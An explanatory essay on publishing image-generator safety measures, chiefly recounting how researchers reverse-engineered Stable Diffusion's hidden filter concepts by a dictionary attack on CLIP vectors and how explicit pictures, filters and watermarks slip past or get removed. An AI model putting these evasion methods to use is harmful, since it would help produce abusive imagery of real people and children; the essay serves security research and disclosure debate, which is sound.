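# Publishing the Safety Measures of Image Generators: Security Gains and Costs in Open and Closed Release

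## Image generators, their safety measures and what "open" means

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many can also edit photographs users upload. Image generators reached the general public in 2022. By November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted about 4 billion images a week from its services, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation*.

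The two harms that weigh most in the debate over image generators are non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual imagery of a real person made or shared without their consent, and an editing model may need only an ordinary photograph to produce it. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, even if it is computer-generated. Black Forest Labs, in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), focused its pre-release tests of the FLUX.2 image models on these two harms. OpenAI, in its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, also tests for violence, hate, extremism, self-harm and political deception, and warns that more realistic pictures could make fakes of real people and events more convincing.

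A developer who wants to prevent such uses must decide whether to release the model itself and how much to tell the public about the measures against misuse. People use the word "open" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### From prompt to picture

A text encoder, often a separate model, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. According to the University of Virginia's *image generation guide*, FLUX.2 uses a language model called Mistral Small as its encoder, whereas the previous generation used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

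The generator then works from those numbers. Most open image models in wide use are diffusion models, which start from noise, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model*. During training, the developer mixes random noise into an enormous number of captioned pictures, at every level of noise, and adjusts the network until it estimates well what to remove. To make a new picture, the program starts with only noise. The network uses the prompt to estimate what to remove, the program removes a little of it, and the cycle repeats. The sample code on the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, a small model that uses a closely related method, runs fifty such steps. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

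Some image generators use other designs. Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and a decoder turns the pieces into pixels. GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sets the layout in one stage and adds the detail in another, as *Refining Words in Pictures* describes.

All of these have weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest FLUX.2 models have 32 billion weights. The smallest has 4 billion and fits in about 13 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card. What a model will or won't draw is spread across its weights, so no single line in the file forbids nudity. Anyone who has the file can run the model without contacting its developer, and can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. A common shortcut, the LoRA, stores the change in a small add-on file.

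### Where a safety measure can sit

Safety measures can start with the training data. A model trained without pornography is less able to produce it. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs removed several categories of sexual imagery and, with help from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company argues that removing lawful nudity also matters because a model can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. Someone who has the weights cannot undo the data selection but can fine-tune the model on the kinds of pictures that were removed. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) thought careful data selection would probably work much better than any filter on the output, but they did not test this.

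After the main training, a developer can also fine-tune the model, altering its weights until it stops producing certain things on request. Black Forest Labs did this over several rounds and hired the firm Cinder to attack successive versions, a practice known as red-teaming. Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier versions. Because these figures are relative, readers can't work out from them how often the released models still fail.

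Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users of an open model can fine-tune such safety changes away. They add that closed models have a similar problem when their developers let customers fine-tune them. Black Forest Labs expects this kind of tampering to take more skill, data and computing power with its models than with rival models. That may be right, but the company concedes that its evaluation could not directly measure resistance to such tampering.

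Prompt checks and image checks are separate programs that run before and after the generator. In ChatGPT, a language model compares each request with OpenAI's policies and refuses some outright. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, and examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts that it had written to be difficult. With the stronger of its two Images 2.5 models, 1.09 per cent of those prompts produced a forbidden picture that reached the user. The service relied heavily on its checks in the sexual category, where they blocked 89.1 per cent of prompts, while 10.4 per cent produced a harmless picture and 0.52 per cent got through. The blocked prompts include those refused before an image was generated, so these figures don't show what the generator alone would have drawn.

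Someone who runs a model on their own computer can skip both checks. Black Forest Labs includes filters for prompts and images in the FLUX.2 [klein] repository. Its licence for the 9-billion-parameter versions requires users to run filters or review images by hand. The 4-billion-parameter versions carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Black Forest Labs only encourages users to filter. This difference matters much less to someone making illegal images at home than to a company with lawyers because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore.

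Watermarks and provenance records help platforms and viewers recognise AI-generated images, but they don't stop anyone from making them. OpenAI attaches a provenance record to each file under the C2PA industry standard and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Black Forest Labs attaches signed C2PA records on its hosted service, and its public code for FLUX.2 [klein] includes an example of a watermark in the pixels. Anyone who runs that code can delete the part that adds the watermark.

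The last place is the user's account. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that after a flagged attempt to obtain sexual material about children, ChatGPT now removes the conversation and locks the user out for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk having their account closed and being reported to the police. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to close. Black Forest Labs watches public developer sites for misuse of its models and sends takedown requests, which can target a public website or a shared add-on file but not a model on a private computer.

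The company also reports that ordinary moderation during deployment can nearly eliminate the weaknesses left in its models. This is encouraging for businesses that want to moderate, but it has little bearing on people who don't.

### Four things a developer can publish

Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, drew on a meeting of more than 40 scholars and practitioners to clarify what "open" might cover. They divide a model into datasets, code and weights, and treat documentation and safeguards as attributes that any part can have. They also distinguish the model from the system around it, because a finished product may add safeguards or risks that the model alone lacks. A discussion of image generators and their safety measures needs to distinguish four items.

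Weights let outsiders run and change the model. Code can include inference code, which runs the finished model and may contain its filters, and training code, which shows how the developer produced the model. Training data would let outsiders check what the model learned from, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research, such as tracing a model's biases to their source, is impossible without it. Documentation here means a public account of what a safety measure covers, how it works, how the developer tested it and where it fails.

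A developer can publish one of these without publishing the others. In November 2026 Nvidia released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image and the code to run it, but only for non-commercial research and evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report. Black Forest Labs (2026) published a summary of the training data for its model FLUX 3. The summary names the kinds of source and mentions safety filtering, but nobody can search it for a particular photograph.

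A developer can also publish documentation for a system without releasing the system. That same November OpenAI (2026) issued a model card for a classifier, a program that scores how likely an image is to be CSAM. The card covers the classifier's architecture, data, evaluation and known limitations. Only vetted organisations can use the classifier itself, through OpenAI's own interface. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call the card's publication rare in a field where platforms have relied on a very small number of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images.

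### Open and closed models

Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, and closed otherwise. The developer of an open model may still exclude some users, for instance by age, and restrict what people do with the model. The developer does not have to release the code or data, or to release the model in stages. Kapoor and colleagues call this split "reductive, but useful", and it does group some unlike models together. Nemotron-Labs-Image counts as open although its licence rules out commercial use, and a model with carefully documented safeguards counts as closed if its weights stay on the developer's servers.

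Control is the reason for drawing the line at the weights. Kapoor and colleagues attribute five properties to open models, each relevant to the measures described above.

Releasing a model's weights gives more people access to it. A developer can try to limit who gets the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA language model, for example, leaked in March 2023. Some people may still lack the expertise or computing power to use the weights.

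Open models are also easier to customise. A hospital or an artist can adapt one to a special purpose, and someone else can use the same techniques to remove a safeguard. The third property is local use. People can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, so sensitive material stays on site.

Developers also cannot recall an open model after release. They can stop distributing the weights and ask hosting sites to do the same, but existing copies keep working and people can pass them on. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that this applies to its own releases, even if someone finds a vulnerability after publication. The operator of a closed service can correct a filter for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can publish a better version but has to rely on people to switch.

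Finally, the developer cannot monitor or moderate use, because by default it never sees what people generate. Kapoor and colleagues describe a partial exception when a specialised company hosts the model, since that company knows which model it is running and could cooperate with the developer. How much all this adds to misuse is a separate question of marginal risk, which is the harm beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible.

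### Two choices, four combinations

Real models exist for every combination of released or withheld weights and documented or undocumented safety measures, although the example for one combination fits only loosely. This suggests that releasing the weights and documenting the safety measures are separate choices.

| | Safety measures documented | Safety measures undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base (2026) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022) |
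| Closed model | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) | DALL·E 2 (2022), in part |

The model card for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base covers data filtering, safety fine-tuning, outside testing, filters and watermarks, but has less detail about failures. Black Forest Labs claims "high resilience" in the card without giving a rate, and its admission about untested fine-tuning appears in a separate article.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.4 in August 2022 with an image filter. Anyone could read the filter's code, but its list of forbidden concepts was hidden. Rando and colleagues found no documentation for the filter, so they had to work out what it did from the code and could not check their reading.

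For ChatGPT Images 2.5, a closed model, OpenAI describes each layer of checks, gives failure rates by category and compares them with those of the previous version. It warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply to one fixed set of prompts. Outsiders still cannot rerun the test, because OpenAI has not published the checking models and the card does not include the prompts.

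DALL·E 2, an earlier OpenAI model, only partly fits its cell in the table. OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of the model's preview and a blog post that outlined its filter, but according to Rando and colleagues, it gave no details of the concepts that the filter blocked. A service that disclosed nothing would fit the cell better, but its placement would be hard to verify.

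A model is "open" if its weights have been released, but how fully its safety measures are "documented" is a matter of degree. A description of a filter may only name a category, or it may include details as specific as the filter's error rates.

### The leading models in late 2026

Closed models lead on quality. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by Elo rating, based on which of two pictures people prefer. In late September 2026, OpenAI's two GPT Image 2.5 models, which power ChatGPT Images 2.5, held the top two places with 1195 and 1189 points. Models from SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta followed closely. The best open model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, came eighteenth with 1035. On the usual Elo scale, its 160-point gap to the leader means people would prefer the leader's picture about seven times in ten.

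The best open model was only roughly a year behind the closed ones, since the highest-rated model on the list from September 2025 or earlier, ByteDance's closed Seedream 4.0, had 1028 points. Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 [dev] were the next-highest open families. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from October 2022, was last with 455 points.

Several releases came after that ranking. OpenAI launched Images 2.6 on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index includes a system card for it. The Chinese company MiniMax followed on 10 November with H3-Image, an open model that generates and edits images and that MiniMax claims can produce 4K pictures in roughly ten seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *MiniMax H3-Image* (2026). Nvidia released Nemotron-Labs-Image on 25 November. Nvidia reports that the wider system it belongs to beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2 on several tests, including BizGenEval,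 where it scored 86.0 to GPT Image 2's 83.2. 凤凰网 notes that GPT Image 2 stayed ahead on two others. The comparison somewhat favours the open model, because GPT Image 2 dates from April and OpenAI had replaced it twice by then, and because Nvidia has released only the image generator, not the full system that earned the scores.

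## The safety filter of Stable Diffusion

The call for documented safety measures in image models goes back to the filter that came with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in August 2022. That October, Javier Rando, Daniel Paleka, David Lindner and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI reverse-engineered the filter. They presented the work at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The filter is a good place to start because it is simple enough to explain completely.

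### Added three days before release

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022, at first only for researchers, and released it to everyone twelve days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the researchers' version had no safety filter until three days before the public release. Researchers therefore had at most three days to find faults in the filter before the model became public.

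The change to the official code added only a couple of dozen lines to the sample script, to load the filter, run it on each finished picture and save the result. Patrick Esser, one of the model's creators, merged the change, which came from a contributor with the username patrickvonplaten. The filter was part of Diffusers, a software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes tools for running them.

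### How the filter worked

The filter checked only the finished picture, not the prompt. It first ran the picture through CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP has one half for images and one for text, and each half converts its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in the version the filter used). An embedding can be pictured as an arrow (a vector) in a space with 768 dimensions. OpenAI trained the two halves together so that the arrow for a picture points in roughly the same direction as the arrow for its caption. For example, the arrow for a photograph of a horse is closer to the arrow for "a horse" than to the arrow for "a kettle".

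The developers described forbidden pictures with 17 words and short phrases, ran each one through CLIP's text encoder and stored the resulting vectors. To check a picture, the program measured how close the picture's vector was to each stored vector.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. The program multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

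cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| × |c|)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Each of the 17 concepts had its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The program blocked a picture if its similarity to any concept was above that concept's threshold. In CLIP, even a picture and a fitting caption usually have a similarity far below 1, so these thresholds are not as low as they look.

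Before the program compared a picture with the 17 concepts, it compared it with three others, named "special care" concepts in the code. A match with one of these lowered all 17 thresholds by 0.01, making the filter stricter for that picture, but did not itself block the picture.

The whole rule fits in two lines. Here v is the picture's vector, c₁ to c₁₇ are the concepts with thresholds t₁ to t₁₇, and s₁ to s₃ are the special care concepts with thresholds u₁ to u₃:

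1. Set a = 0.01 if cos(v, sⱼ) > uⱼ for at least one special care concept. Otherwise set a = 0.
2. Block the picture if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a for at least one of the 17 concepts.

Rando and colleagues give this rule in Appendix C of their paper, but the appendix swaps the two values of a. The order above follows the description in the body of the paper and the public code, a copy of which is in Hugging Face's *safety checker*.

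The following example of the special care step uses the filter's own thresholds but invented similarities. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to the word "nude", which has a threshold of 0.19, and is well below the thresholds of the other 16 concepts. If it matches no special care concept, a is 0, and the user sees the picture because 0.185 is less than 0.19. If it also has a similarity of 0.23 to "young child", a special care concept with a threshold of 0.22, a becomes 0.01 and the threshold for "nude" falls to 0.18. Since 0.185 is more than 0.18, the program turns every pixel black.

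An adjustment of 0.01 matters because the 17 thresholds all lie within 0.04 of each other. The programmers warn in a code comment that a larger adjustment would strengthen the filter but also block more harmless pictures. They had to settle that trade-off by hand, for the adjustment and for every threshold.

### What the developers hid, and why

The code, the 20 vectors with their thresholds, and CLIP were all public. The developers withheld only the words from which they had made the vectors. But because there was no documentation, readers had to discover from the code that special care concepts existed.

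Without the words, the rest was not much help. The code records the number of each concept a picture matches, so a programmer could learn that a picture had matched concept 5, but not what concept 5 was. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes getting a black square instead of a picture of dolphins. The message warned of potential NSFW content ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual or shocking material) and suggested trying another prompt or another random start. Boykis had worked in content moderation, but could only guess that the dolphin picture was too close to one of the sexual terms.

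The missing words mattered more to downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model. A company with a drawing app for children, for instance, would want to know whether the filter blocks gore. Users of Diffusers asked publicly what the original concepts were. Rando and colleagues report that the developers did not point them to a plain list, although one turned up later.

The developers gave two different reasons for keeping the filter's concepts secret. The first is in Stable Diffusion's model card. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the contributor natolambert proposed a paragraph saying that the concepts were hidden "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter", and patrickvonplaten accepted it. A user then asked in the discussion for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity, explaining that people might want to be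 sure the model would not produce certain things, or to know whether the filter was hiding too much. In the last message, someone passes the question on to two other people.

Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and with the people who had built the model into Hugging Face's software. The developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and gave the second reason for hiding the words, which was to avoid exposing users to explicit content.

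Rando and colleagues accept this point but think the disadvantages outweigh it. They seem to be right, because the developers could easily have met the concern by stating in one sentence that the filter covered nudity and sex but not violence. This would have spared readers the crude words and still told downstream developers what they most needed to know. The user in the thread had asked for little more than that.

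### How the researchers recovered the words

The vectors protected the filter's words from reverse-engineering about as well as hashing protects a weak password. Websites normally store each password in a scrambled form, called a hash, that nobody can unscramble directly. But someone who steals the hashes can scramble a long list of likely passwords and look for matches. This is called a dictionary attack, and it succeeds when people choose common passwords. The vectors were vulnerable to the same method because only a small set of words is likely to appear in a filter for explicit images.

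CLIP is also easier to attack than a proper hash. With a hash, a guess that is wrong by one letter gives a completely different result, so the attacker can't tell how close the guess was. CLIP is designed to place related words close together, so a close guess shows up as a high similarity.

Rando and colleagues first had to find out which version of CLIP the filter used. They found the answer in proposed code changes that nobody had merged. They then compiled a dictionary from common English words, lists of profanity and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums, ran it through CLIP and compared the results with the stored vectors. A similarity of 1 meant they had the exact word. When no single word matched, they could often guess a phrase such as "explicit content" from the closest words. The computation took about a minute on a graphics card that cloud companies rent out for less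 than a dollar.

Researchers recovered 15 of the filter's 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, their best guesses had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the actual concepts. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and none covered violence or gore. The researchers also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly and came close on the third, with a similarity of 0.94. All three described children.

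After the paper came out, somebody told Rando and colleagues that the plain list was in a repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that compiled Stable Diffusion's training images. Nothing in Stable Diffusion's materials linked to it. Even someone who found the repository could easily have missed the connection, because its readme, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, describes a different filter, a small trained network that scores each image from 0 to 1.

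The list confirmed the attack and corrected the guesses. One important correction was to a concept that Rando and colleagues had guessed was "naked person" but was really "naked child". A developer with only the reconstruction would have concluded that the filter covered children only in the special care step, when one of the 17 blocking concepts was also about them. The LAION list also has five special care concepts, whereas Stable Diffusion used three, and Rando and colleagues could not find out why.

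### What the filter let through and what it blocked

Rando and colleagues tested the filter on both pictures and words. The filter did not stop violent pictures, including violent pictures of children. It also placed no limits on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI's DALL·E prohibited at the time.

The tests had already shown that violence got through before the researchers had the list. The list showed that this happened because the filter had no concept for violence, so no adjustment of the thresholds could have fixed it properly. From the tests alone, a downstream developer could have thought that the filter was bad at recognising violence and might improve with a lower threshold.

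The filter blocked many straightforward requests for sexual pictures, but it was unreliable even there. CLIP summarises a picture in one vector. If nudity is only one element in a busy scene, the rest of the scene moves the vector away from the one for the word "nude", and the similarity can drop below the threshold. In one test, the researchers found that explicit pictures got through about half the time. They suggest checking the parts of a picture separately, retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or adding a check on the prompt.

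Rando and colleagues did not need the hidden words to exploit this weakness, because it came from the way the filter measured pictures. An attacker who had the words would have known what the filter was for, but most people could guess that anyway.

The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump in a swimsuit jumping into a pool, the filter blocked 8 of 15 results, none of them explicit. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". All the blocked pictures exceeded the threshold for "nsfw". CLIP had apparently learned to associate Trump with that label. The filter also blocked some abstract pictures, including one that matched both a special care concept and "nude".

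Fifteen pictures are too few for a reliable error rate, but the example shows how knowing a filter's concepts helps outsiders explain its errors. Rando and colleagues worry that hidden concepts could be used for censorship, and a filter that blocks pictures of one politician but not another looks a lot like censorship. From the vectors alone, outsiders could not have ruled out that the developers had put Trump's name on the list. The recovered words showed that they hadn't, and that the cause was a flaw in CLIP.

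Other researchers have since measured how the filter performs on more pictures. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022), the filter blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76 per cent of the set, which implies a total of about 260,000. Some were plainly false alarms, such as pictures for the term "System Clock", while some sexual pictures got through. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), a study of inappropriate images, used other classifiers because the filter raised too many false alarms.

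*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming project, found that the filter flagged only 40 per cent of the pictures that people had marked unsafe, partly because some of them were violent or hateful and the filter had no concept for either. *UnsafeBench* (2024) measured the filter's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a classifier misses unsafe pictures and when it flags safe ones. The filter scored 0.833 on photographs from the web and 0.727 on AI-generated pictures, the kind it was built to check.

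The most recent comparison is in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), which needed an automatic checker for its study of newer image generators. Two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements. The filter matched their labels on 59.0 per cent of the pictures, compared with 73.5 per cent for a checker from the research project Unsafe Diffusion and 89.2 per cent for the Moderation API service. The comparison is a little unfair because the filter dates from 2022 and covers only sexual content, but a developer who assumed that "safety filter" meant protection against unsafe pictures in general would have been badly misled.

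### Limits of the case

The filter was weak, and its developers had not documented it. Documentation would not have made it better at recognising nudity, but a downstream developer who knew that it ignored violence could have added another filter for violent images. Rando and colleagues argue that the lack of documentation prevented developers from doing this. That is plausible, but they did not count how many developers relied on the filter or find out what those developers would have done with a better description.

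The filter was also unusually easy to reconstruct, because it depended on a short list of common words whose vectors anyone could download. Many filters are instead classifiers trained on thousands of labelled pictures, with no list of words to guess. The operator of a closed service can also keep its filter on its own servers, where outsiders can see only which requests it blocks. A dictionary attack would fail against either kind of filter. The case is therefore good evidence that hiding a guessable list gives little protection, but much weaker evidence about secrecy in general.

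Hiding the words protected very little, even before the researchers recovered them. People who ran Stable Diffusion on their own computers could remove the filter, so they did not need the words. The list could have helped only someone using another person's service that kept the filter on, and that user could download the same filter and test pictures on it at home without knowing the words.

Nobody seems to have measured whether making the list public helped people evade the filter on such services or helped developers build better filters. There are only a few examples on the developers' side. Rando and colleagues published a notebook in which anyone can test a picture and see which concepts it matches. In *Custom Safety checker class*, a developer tries to use the list of 17 concepts to build a version of the filter with custom concepts, but gets stuck loading the weights. *DiffGuard*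 (2024), which proposes a text-based checker, relies on the earlier reverse-engineering to explain what the filter covers and repeats the complaint that the filter's developers never documented this.

### What became of the filter

Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 no longer included the filter in their standard set-up. In *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a user named samulik asked how to switch it on and learned that developers could add it by hand. A reply in *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the same was true of SDXL, a later and larger model. A company that moved from version 1 to a newer model could lose its output filter unless someone noticed and restored it.

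Adding the filter by hand had risks. In samulik's thread, another developer followed the instructions and everything seemed to run, but the program returned "None" instead of a verdict for very explicit pictures. The cause was an outdated version of Diffusers, and an update fixed it. The developer noticed the problem only because they had tested the filter on pictures it should have blocked.

Researchers still use the old filter as a baseline. *Hyperbolic Safety Aware Vision Language* (2025) compares newer classifiers with simpler methods, including the filter's, still with 17 fixed phrases.

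The filter's documentation has hardly improved. In September 2022 the filter had no model card. The file history in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, the repository of the Munich research group that shared the filter, shows that a card was added some time after the weights. By mid-2026 CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* still had "More information needed" under training data, testing data, metrics and results. Its several accuracy figures are OpenAI's, and they measure how well CLIP classifies people by gender, race and age rather than how well the filter works. The card also instructs readers to use the filter with Diffusers and not with Transformers, another Hugging Face library, but its sample code loads the filter from Transformers.

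The last message in samulik's thread is from somebody at a start-up that generates a lot of images. They were considering adding the filter and asked for at least a rough estimate of how long it would take per image, because they lacked the resources to experiment. Nobody replied. The model card's speed field also reads "More information needed".

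## The argument for publishing safety measures

Rando and colleagues concluded from Stable Diffusion's filter that developers should document their safety measures openly, even if the model stays closed, and keep an up-to-date public account of each measure's limits. They also want a shared list of known filter failures, like the computer industry's lists of software vulnerabilities, and a named contact for anyone who finds a new failure.

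These ideas come from computer security, where most specialists reject security by obscurity, which relies on attackers not knowing how a protection works. For image generators, the case for publishing has five premises. A reader can accept some and reject others, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

### 1. A protection should hold even if attackers know its design

Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The famous one is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it does no harm if the enemy captures it. He was referring to the code books, tables and machines, which an army has to give to many people and risks losing in every battle. The requirement did not cover the key, the word or number that correspondents agree on to set up the cipher. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly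 and neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

The key does stay secret, and the correspondents must be able to change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget this part. An army that loses a cipher machine can keep using the same model with a new key. If the design were the secret, the army would have to replace every machine.

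Modern ciphers have far more keys than anyone could try. A common key length is 128 bits, which allows 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knew every detail of the method and tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Publishing the method therefore helps attackers very little, and it lets experts check the method for mistakes.

Hiding the design can still help a bit. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that a good protection may be harder to attack if attackers must first work out what it is, but they object to relying on this. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly argues that hiding the design of a machine learning system makes an attacker's work harder, but that motivated attackers can get around it.

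Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to a content filter because the filter has no key. Everyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion got the same vectors and thresholds, so no secret remained to hinder an attacker. Anyone who cites Kerckhoffs in favour of publishing a filter should be able to say what would serve as the key.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) offers a useful test for what a defender may keep secret. The paper, which gives advice on evaluating defences against inputs altered to fool a model, assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. It lets the defender keep a small secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed secret number added to every output would fail, for example, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed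 one.

The words behind Stable Diffusion's filter are poor candidates for secrecy, because researchers recovered nearly all of them and a developer can't replace "nude" with an unrelated word and still block nudity. The filter's thresholds are slightly better candidates. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, recommends publishing a system's design and evaluation methods but sharing filter thresholds only through trusted channels. The operator of a closed service can change a threshold in minutes, but the trade-off between missed and wrongly blocked pictures keeps the useful range narrow, and users can learn roughly where the threshold lies from what the service blocks.

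Some researchers have tried to build a real key into a classifier. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that monitors the values inside a neural network for signs of a manipulated input. The defender chooses which values to monitor and how, and can change this choice after an attack. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) puts a secret component into the classifier and assumes the attacker knows the rest of the architecture and the training data. It explicitly excludes attackers with full access, which anyone who downloads a model and its filter has. Keys like these might help a closed service against manipulated pictures, but they would not help a filter recognise violence if it was never meant to.

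A watermark shows what a working key looks like. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, published both their method and their code. The method changes the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. This noise is a long list of numbers, about half of them positive and half negative. The program uses a secret key to produce a list of plus and minus ones, c, that looks random to anyone without the key. It then draws ordinary random numbers, y, keeps their sizes and takes the signs from c:

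zᵢ = cᵢ × |yᵢ|

If c begins +1, −1, −1 and y begins 0.4, 1.1, −0.7, the starting noise begins 0.4, −1.1, −0.7. The model then makes the picture as usual. To check a picture later, the program runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then uses the key to test whether the signs of the estimate fit the pattern. The estimate contains mistakes, but the pattern has enough redundancy for the test to work despite many of them.

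Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier to spot the watermark, and it failed, though it quickly learned to spot the other watermarks they tested. They warn that the mathematical proof does not cover their practical settings and that nobody should use the scheme where undetectability is critical. Because the method is public, other cryptographers can look for weaknesses, as *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) does for the type of code behind the watermark.

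A watermark can have a key because it records who made the picture, which isn't visible in the picture itself. A nudity filter has nothing comparable to hide, because anyone can see nudity. Even for watermarks, a key solves only part of the problem. Gunn and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot make equally good pictures without the provider, but someone with an open model can.

Google DeepMind was more cautious with its own watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the threats and trade-offs considered for a system that has marked over ten billion images and video frames, but only trusted testers can use the service that checks for the mark. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. One measure they mention is limiting how many queries the detector accepts per second.

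The operator of a closed image generator can protect a filter by limiting attempts, closing accounts and changing the filter when it fails. These measures are imperfect substitutes for a secret key, but they don't depend on hiding the design. The developer of an open model can use none of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard and monitor models with public weights.

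Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore a good rule for designing a filter but a weak reason for publishing all of it. Developers should assume that attackers will learn how the filter works, because they often do, but that doesn't settle whether developers should publish the exact settings. The lack of a secret key matters much less when a developer publishes only a general description. If a developer states that a filter ignores violence, an attacker learns only what a few attempts would have shown.

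### 2. Outsiders find flaws that the developer missed

Developers tend to test for the problems they have thought of. Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, argue that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that if enough people examine the code, someone will easily find the problems the developers missed. This is the "many eyes" argument, also called Linus's Law.

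Hall and colleagues describe how people in computer security apply this idea. Companies pay outsiders who report flaws, and academic conferences publish papers on how to break well-known systems. NIST, the American standards agency, runs contests for new ciphers. Every entrant must publish a full description of its cipher, and specialists attack the candidates over several rounds.

Hall and colleagues also give the example of anonymised data. Organisations used to remove names from sensitive records, such as people's Netflix histories, and publish the rest. Some specialists had doubts, but most organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers had identified people in the published data. The research led to better methods and more caution, but it came too late for the people in those records, because nobody could withdraw the data.

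The obvious weakness of the "many eyes" argument is that publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. Ben Laurie worked on the security of two widely used open-source programs, the Apache web server and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. In *Open Source and Security*, he recounts that he put off reviewing OpenSSL's code because it was large and messy and he was sure he would find problems. He reviewed it only when the American military funded the work, and he found exploitable flaws in code that anyone could already have read.

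Laurie concludes that the slogan is true of fixing known flaws but false of finding security flaws. Most users never look at the code until something breaks, and most who do look lack the training to spot a vulnerability. Hoepman and Jacobs, in *Increased Security Through Open Source*, support open code but list the same objection, and add that attackers will certainly be looking for flaws.

This is a serious objection to the slogan but a less serious one to publication. As Laurie says, people who want to check open code can. This access helped in the case of InterBase, Borland's commercial database program, which for at least six years contained a deliberate back door that let outsiders into any database. Borland published the code in July 2000, and by December programmers working with it had found the back door.

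Image filters are also easier to test than encryption software. Recognizing a dangerous line of OpenSSL takes an expert, but anyone can see that a gory picture got past a filter. Laurie notes that people usually discover vulnerabilities when a program misbehaves on strange input, and only then investigate why. Outsiders, including attackers, can therefore find many of a filter's failures without seeing its code.

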